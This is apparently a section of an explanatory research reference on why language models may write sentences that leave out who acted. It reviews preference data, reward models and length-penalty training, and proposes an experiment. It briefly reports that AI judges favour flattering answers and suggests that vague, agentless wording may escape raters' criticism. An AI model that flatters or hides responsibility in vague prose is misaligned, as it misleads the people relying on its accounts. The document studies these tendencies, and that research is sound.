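| Preference data | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone | +5 |
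| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 |
| PRISM | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Impersonal, analytical descriptions | −9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, including attribution to third parties | −21 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

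The only result that mentions a bureaucratic tone is positive but probably not distinguishable from chance, because only seven of the 16 features from that collection clearly predicted raters' choices, and nine had larger effects than this one. The two similar features from PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics, have opposite effects. The table gives little reason to think that raters everywhere like impersonal prose.

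It also shows that preferences differ by source. Reddit users favored slang and Chatbot Arena users penalized noncommittal framing, while PRISM's raters favored formal neutrality in at least one respect. Developers often combine several preference datasets, so the effect on a model's prose could depend on the mixture.

Tone is also a poor measure of whether a sentence names an agent, since an impersonal sentence can still name the council. The method might not detect agents at all, because the lists of numbers that represent meaning may be nearly the same for "The council cut the benefits" and "The benefits were cut". Raters can also express a preference only where the two answers differ. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the competing answers, and their style varied little. If those answers all left out the council, we couldn't tell from the raters' choices whether they wanted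 it named.

One experiment shows that changing the data changes what a reward model learns. In Chatbot Arena, users tended to vote against answers that refused harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere. If researchers could identify pairs in which one answer omits an agent, they could reverse those choices too and see whether the reward model's scores changed.

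It is also possible to examine the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a weighted sum of components:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is the strength of a component in the answer, and each w is its learned weight. GPT-4o labeled the components from texts that activated them. One label was "ethical considerations", and another concerned calculations and programming. If one component responded mainly to clauses without agents, its weight would show whether the model rewarded them. But there may be no such component, since the reported examples concern subject matter and values more than grammar.

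In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used preference training to teach a small add-on to strengthen or weaken components inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They then switched off its effect on different kinds of component. In the larger model, switching it off for style components raised the training error from 2.46 to 3.21, while switching it off for components related to honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.67. Preference training therefore depended heavily on style. But "style" here meant lists, punctuation and other formatting, so the finding doesn't show that the training affected whether sentences name who acts.

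### Why raters might favor agentless prose

If raters do favor agentless prose, it may be because it sounds expert. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Researchers and officials often write without naming agents, so a hurried rater could take that style the same way. This is conjecture, and the experiment on jargon counts against it, since people rejected needless technical language about four times out of five. But they had to justify each choice in writing, and contractors paid a fixed amount per item have less reason to read so closely.

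Agentless prose may also offend fewer people. "Maria's payslips went missing" leaves out the accusation in "The council lost Maria's payslips", so raters who disagree about the council could accept it equally well. This explanation fits the preference for nonpartisan language in PRISM and the finding in Community Alignment that optimistic answers without social criticism won 12 percentage points more often. But an answer can name the council without using partisan language, and PRISM's raters also penalized answers that refused to give an opinion on controversial topics, so they seem to have cared more about balance than about avoiding opinions.

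Errors are also harder to catch in sentences that leave out the agent. Bharadwaj and colleagues speculate that vague statements may escape criticism in training data because they are less falsifiable. "The council cut the benefits" is false if a national agency made the cut, but "The benefits were cut" is true whichever body made it. A rater who checks facts would penalize only the first sentence. Preferring the second is sensible when the model doesn't know who acted, because naming an agent would be a guess.

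When the model can name the agent correctly, doing so makes the answer more useful, and raters generally reward specific information. In Community Alignment, direct answers with concrete, practical suggestions won 36 percentage points more often. Whether training encourages omission could therefore depend on how heavily raters penalize a wrong name. Suppose naming the right agent earns 0.1 more reward than naming none, and naming the wrong one earns 0.4 less. Naming an agent then increases the average reward only if the model is right more than 80 percent of the time. If the model had a 70 percent chance of being right that the council cut Maria's benefits, it would earn more on average by leaving the council out, even though every rater would have preferred the correct name to none.

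## Other causes, and an experiment to separate them

A model could also learn to leave out agents outside preference training. Clark and colleagues suspect verifiable-reward training in their October 2026 study, which is mainly about why newer models' writing is hard to read. One feature they counted, the inanimate subject, can hide an agent, and other researchers could adapt their training experiment to test for missing agents.

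### Hard sentences in newer models

Clark and colleagues collected writing from 14 models. Nine were frontier or near-frontier models: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The other five were small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, two of them base models. All 14 wrote essays for school assignments. Twelve also held casual conversations, with another model playing the user, and the nine larger models fixed bugs in five published programs.

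The researchers then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading, including rare word combinations, stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and clauses that leave out an optional "that" ("the job you hate"). All nine larger models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one. Most also stacked more nouns and put related words farther apart.

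Clark and colleagues compared the models' use of inanimate subjects with people's only in the essays, where the human writers were American students with high marks. In conversation and coding, the only comparison was with the models' own sentences after a program had translated them into Japanese and back. The translated versions mostly had fewer inanimate subjects, but translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. The result therefore shows that a plainer version existed, but not that a person would have chosen it.

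Newer models can be easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make prose hard to read, and the margins of error didn't overlap in eight of the comparisons. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic changed, so they can't tell what caused the improvement. But it suggests that these habits aren't an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

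### When a thing takes the agent's place

In one essay, Opus 5.5 wrote of "the exact skills the worksheet hoped to teach". A worksheet can't hope, so most readers will think of the teacher who assigned it. The teacher is still implied, but the worksheet has replaced the teacher as the subject of the verb. In a coding session, Claude Fable 5 wrote that "the docstring promises" something. A docstring is a programmer's note explaining a piece of code, so "the docstring" here stands for whoever wrote it.

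Other sentences with inanimate subjects don't hide an agent. One of the coding examples, "is_file() swallows that and returns False", describes what a function does when it runs, so naming the programmer would add nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra's "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" is a figure of speech and doesn't conceal anyone's action.

Inanimate subjects are harmful when readers can't tell from them which person is meant. If Kimi K2.5 writes that "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions", readers need to have learned earlier who objected. Clark and colleagues were studying reading difficulty, so they counted both kinds of inanimate subject together. A model could therefore use far more inanimate subjects than people do and still omit agents at the same rate.

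### Training under a length penalty

To test whether pressure to compress writing can change grammar, Clark and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. A description might list the event "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the thing mailed, "a book". A program checked the sentence and calculated the reward:

reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

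Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty for each token. The researchers used four values of λ, from 0 to 0.1, and trained the model with and without the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 24 runs.

The model could express each event in two ways. For three of the four trained constructions, one way was a token shorter, as in "knew (that) the answer was wrong". Without the penalty for moving away, any length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 percent of the time. Including the penalty for moving away made the shift more gradual. The shift also spread to closely related constructions that the model hadn't been trained on, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked".

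The effect barely spread to unrelated constructions. Of the four tested, only the genitive shifted toward the shorter form ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the penalty for moving away from the original model. The passive didn't shift, and neither did "all (of) the cookies", which had little room to shift because the model already favored the short form.

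The result for passives is weak evidence about missing agents, because both versions included the agent, as in "a falling branch hit it" and "it was hit by a falling branch". The program also gave no credit for correctness to any sentence that left out a participant, so the training could never reward dropping one.

A program that checks only a final number or a piece of code wouldn't enforce this. The formula for ideal training, which Clark and colleagues also use, gives a rough idea of what could happen. The length penalty multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by exp(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. "The benefits were cut" is three words shorter than the same sentence with "by the council", but only one word shorter than "The council cut the benefits". In the table, each word counts as one token,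 β is 0.04, as in the experiment, and the starting model omits the agent 20 percent of the time.

| λ | Omission if the alternative is a passive with "by" | Omission if the alternative is active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35% | 24% |
| 0.03 | 70% | 35% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% | 75% |

Pressure to be brief could therefore make a model omit the agent much more often, but the effect would be much smaller in a model that would otherwise write active sentences. Brevity pressure would also discourage passives with a "by" phrase, since the active version is shorter and still names the agent.

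### Why suspicion falls on verifiable rewards

Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human feedback rewards longer answers. If the newer models are under pressure to compress, that pressure probably has another source. Verifiable-reward training is a plausible one because it doesn't penalize a confusing explanation if the answer is right. Within the Olmo 3 family, the differences from the translated versions also grew from the base model to Instruct, and again from Instruct to Think, which reasons at length before answering.

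The Olmo comparison can't show which stage of post-training produces the style, though, because Instruct and Think both went through all three stages, with different data. Instruct stayed fairly close to the student essays on rare word combinations and unusual verbs, so these stages don't always produce the style.

Clark and colleagues taught the small model to be brief by penalizing it for every token. They don't show that the makers of the nine larger models that prompted the experiment did the same, and they acknowledge that ideally they would have studied such models during post-training. The experiment establishes that a length penalty can change grammar, which makes it a possible explanation for the larger models' grammar but not a confirmed one.

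### Example answers and text by earlier models

A model could also learn to leave out agents by imitating example answers in supervised fine-tuning, as Olmo 3 may have done with answers from GPT-4.1. When the example answers are public, researchers can easily measure how often they omit agents and check whether the model moves toward that rate.

Base models may also learn the habit from text that earlier models wrote. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" in 94 percent of the 2026 research papers they examined, compared with 36 percent of those from 2019. They think many of the recent authors had help from a model, and expect future models to learn from the style of such papers.

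Preference training could still be the original cause in either route. If raters' choices led GPT-4.1 to omit agents and Olmo 3 then copied the habit from GPT-4.1, claim 3 would be true for GPT-4.1 but not for Olmo 3.

Em dashes show how training text and later tuning might combine. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 tuned models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and the two Llama models used none, while a small sample of published essays by people averaged 3.2. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 per 1,000 words. Freeburg argues that training text creates the tendency and that human feedback then strengthens or removes it.

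The evidence for this account is weak, because the base model's figure comes from 10 samples and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The direction of the change still shows that tuning can remove a habit as well as add one. One company's tuning might likewise reduce agent omission while another's increases it, so a result for Llama may not hold for GPT.

Boggia points out that the way a program picks words can also exaggerate a model's habits. Developers often set a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words more likely. If a single word decides between two wordings and the model gives one of them a 60 percent chance, a temperature of 0.6 raises that to about 66 percent. Always picking the most likely word would raise it to 100 percent. Two versions of a model could therefore appear to differ in style because someone ran them with different settings.

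### Developers' written rules

Developers also describe in writing how they want their models to sound, as OpenAI does in its published Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version had a section on style that covered formatting and delivery, with bullet points and code snippets as examples, and another on keeping a warm, empathetic and helpful manner. Rules like these could affect prose at more than one stage, because the people who write example answers and the people or models that judge answers may all follow them.

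Neither section, as OpenAI describes it, is about naming who did something, but a request for concise or neutral answers might still encourage a model to leave that out. Developers can also deliberately change a very specific habit. Freeburg cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public acknowledgment that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT used em dashes because of users' preferences.

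On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of the detailed style guidance. One of the values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model does. This could encourage a coding assistant to write "I deleted the file" instead of "The file was deleted", though both sentences are true.

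Comparing OpenAI models from before and after the change would not isolate its effect, because the models would differ in many other ways. Retiring a rule also doesn't remove the example answers and judgments that people produced while it applied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so there may be little difference to find.

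### A proposed test of preferences

The experiment below is this reference's own proposal. It would test whether people and reward models favor sentences that omit the agent, follow one open model through its training, and then change the training to see whether the model's writing changes.

The preference test uses minimal pairs. The judges see Maria's case file, which shows that the council cut her benefits, and her question about them. They choose between two answers of the same length that differ only in whether they name the council.

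| Construction | Agent named | Agent omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The benefits were cut by the council. | The benefits were cut in the spring. |
| Nominalization | The council's reduction left Maria short of rent. | The latest reduction left Maria short of rent. |
| Inanimate subject | The council's review cut Maria's benefits. | The latest review cut Maria's benefits. |

The replacement words add information of their own, so a judge might choose "in the spring" because it gives the date. Each sentence needs several replacements, such as "after a review" and "without much warning", so that no single one decides the result. Another set of pairs should compare "The council cut the benefits" with "The benefits were cut by the council". Both name the agent, so a preference between them would be due to the passive itself or its two extra words.

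Half of the questions should already mention the council, as in "Why did the council cut my benefits?" The reader then knows who acted whichever answer they read, so preferring the one that omits the council would be a matter of style. In the other half, an answer that omits the council leaves the reader not knowing who acted, and a preference for it would be more worrying.

*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) used a similar method to test how language models respond to wording. It described the same situations in the active voice, a passive with "by", an agentless passive and a passive with "get". For a car break-in, the models predicted that a bystander would seek police help in 80.6 percent of answers to the passive with "by" and 75.8 percent of answers to the agentless passive. The paper attributes such differences to whether an agent is mentioned. That explanation is doubtful, because the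 active version also mentioned an agent ("someone breaking into a car") and its figure was 76.8 percent. The proposed pairs would avoid this problem by changing the agent and the grammar separately.

The judges should include people, reward models and general-purpose language models, because developers use all of them. The reward models should come from different developers and be trained on different data, since the four that Zamaraeva and colleagues tested belong to one family. General-purpose models can have strong preferences that people don't share. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, these models chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

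### How many ratings it would take

If people's preference for omission is as slight as the 52.4 percent that Juzek and Ward found for overused words, a small study would probably miss it. For a true preference p, the number of independent ratings needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference. With p = 0.524, n is about 3,400.

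Juzek and Ward's 4,039 ratings gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, since their standard error was twice what 4,039 independent ratings would give. The main reason is probably that they used just 30 pairs. They report a variance between pairs of 0.006, which with 30 pairs is enough to produce a standard error of 1.4 points.

Using more pairs would fix this. If the variance between pairs stayed the same, about 910 pairs with four ratings each would be enough, or roughly 3,650 ratings in total. Each person should judge only a few pairs, because having people judge many would cause a similar problem.

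Even this study could miss a preference that matters. If β is 0.1, a 51 percent preference is enough to raise omission from 20 to 27 percent under ideal training, and detecting that preference would take about 19,600 ratings. If the study found no preference among human raters, it would limit how strong their preference could be but wouldn't rule one out.

Reward models are easier to test because each one gives an exact score. For a model trained with DPO, researchers can work out the preference it learned by rearranging the formula for ideal training:

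reward gap = β × ln(odds of omission after training / odds before)

The odds come from the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair. If the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and β is 0.1, the gap is about 0.04, which corresponds to a 51 percent preference. This is the preference that training put into the model, which may differ from what the raters wanted.

### Measuring each checkpoint

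The next part of the experiment would measure the agent-omission rate in an open model after each stage of its training. Olmo 3 is suitable because its developers have published the checkpoints and much of the data. Each checkpoint would write reports from the same case files. Coders would then compare each report with a list of the events and their agents, without knowing which checkpoint wrote the report.

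All the checkpoints need a prompt that a base model can continue. Clark and colleagues gave their base models the assignment followed by the line "Essay:", and "Report:" could serve the same purpose here. The temperature must also be the same for all the checkpoints.

Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100 independent events per checkpoint. If each report describes eight events and the correlation between them is 0.2, which is a guess, the researchers would need about 330 reports per checkpoint.

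The model must also omit agents more often than people do. Zamaraeva and colleagues couldn't find the source of "rather than" in Tülu 3 partly because Tülu 3 rarely used it. If the final version of Olmo 3 names agents as often as people do, its checkpoints can't explain why a commercial model omits them, and the researchers should look for another open model.

### Changing the training

A rise at the preference stage would show when the habit appeared, but not which part of the data produced it. To find out, researchers could return to the checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning and repeat the preference stage with four versions of the data:

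- the original pairs;
- the original pairs, rewritten so that both answers name the same agents, with the judges' choices unchanged;
- the original pairs plus minimal pairs in which the answer that names the agent always wins;
- the original pairs plus the same minimal pairs, with the winners chosen at random.

The rewritten pairs are the best test of the cause because they remove only the difference in naming agents and keep other differences, such as accuracy and tone. If training on the original pairs increases the omission of agents and training on the rewritten pairs does not, the difference in naming caused the increase.

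When the version that names the agent wins every minimal pair, training reverses the suspected preference. The model should then omit agents less often than it does when the winners are random. If it does, that would show that preference training can control the habit, but not that it caused it, because training can remove a tendency that came from somewhere else. If the model doesn't omit agents less often, either the training was too weak or the pairs were too unlike the reports, and a null result with the rewritten pairs would mean little.

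Researchers should run each version several times. When Clark and colleagues trained their small model with no length penalty and no penalty for moving away, its final use of the short forms was anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending only on the random starting conditions.

Coders should also count every way of omitting the agent, because a model may replace one construction with another. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers in the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, it used "rather than" less and the similar pattern "X, not Y" more. A model that learns to avoid "The benefits were cut" might likewise switch to "The benefits fell". It might also start to invent agents, so coders must check that the agents it names are correct.

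To test the effect of verifiable rewards, researchers could repeat the length-penalty experiment with a program that checks the facts of an event but not whether the sentence names the agent. This would take little computing on a small model, as Clark and colleagues' 24 runs took about 31 hours on a single graphics processor. A larger version could start from Olmo 3's checkpoint after preference training and use several length penalties, including zero.

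### What each result would mean

The table includes small additional experiments for training text and written rules, which the checkpoints alone can't test.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges prefer omission itself | Judges favor omission in minimal pairs, and the rise at the preference stage disappears with rewritten pairs | The rate doesn't rise at the preference stage, or rises just as much with rewritten pairs |
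| Judges prefer another trait that accompanies omission | The rate rises at the preference stage, but judges don't favor omission in minimal pairs | The preference in minimal pairs is large enough to explain the whole rise |
| Example answers | The rate moves toward that of the examples during supervised fine-tuning, and examples that name agents prevent this | The rate stays the same during supervised fine-tuning, although the examples omit more agents than the base model does |
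| Pressure to be brief in verifiable-reward training | The rate rises at this stage, and rises more with a larger length penalty | The rate doesn't rise, or rises equally without a penalty |
| Text by earlier models | A base model trained on such text omits more agents than an otherwise identical one trained without it | The two base models omit agents equally often |
| Written style rules | Judges who receive the rule choose omission more often than judges who don't, and a model trained on their choices omits more agents | The rule changes neither the judges' choices nor the model |

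More than one cause may contribute, and comparing the checkpoints would help to estimate the share of each. If the base model omitted 10 percent of agents, and the rate rose to 25 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 30 percent after preference training, the example answers would probably be the main cause, even if raters also preferred omission. If the base model already omitted 30 percent, tuning wouldn't be needed to explain the omissions, though it might be preserving them.

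Outside researchers can't run the whole experiment on Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the checkpoints or the preference data. Researchers can still measure how often the finished models omit agents, and test whether the models favor agentless sentences when used as judges. The company that trained a commercial model would have to run the rest of the experiment, or give outside researchers access, to find out which training stage is responsible.
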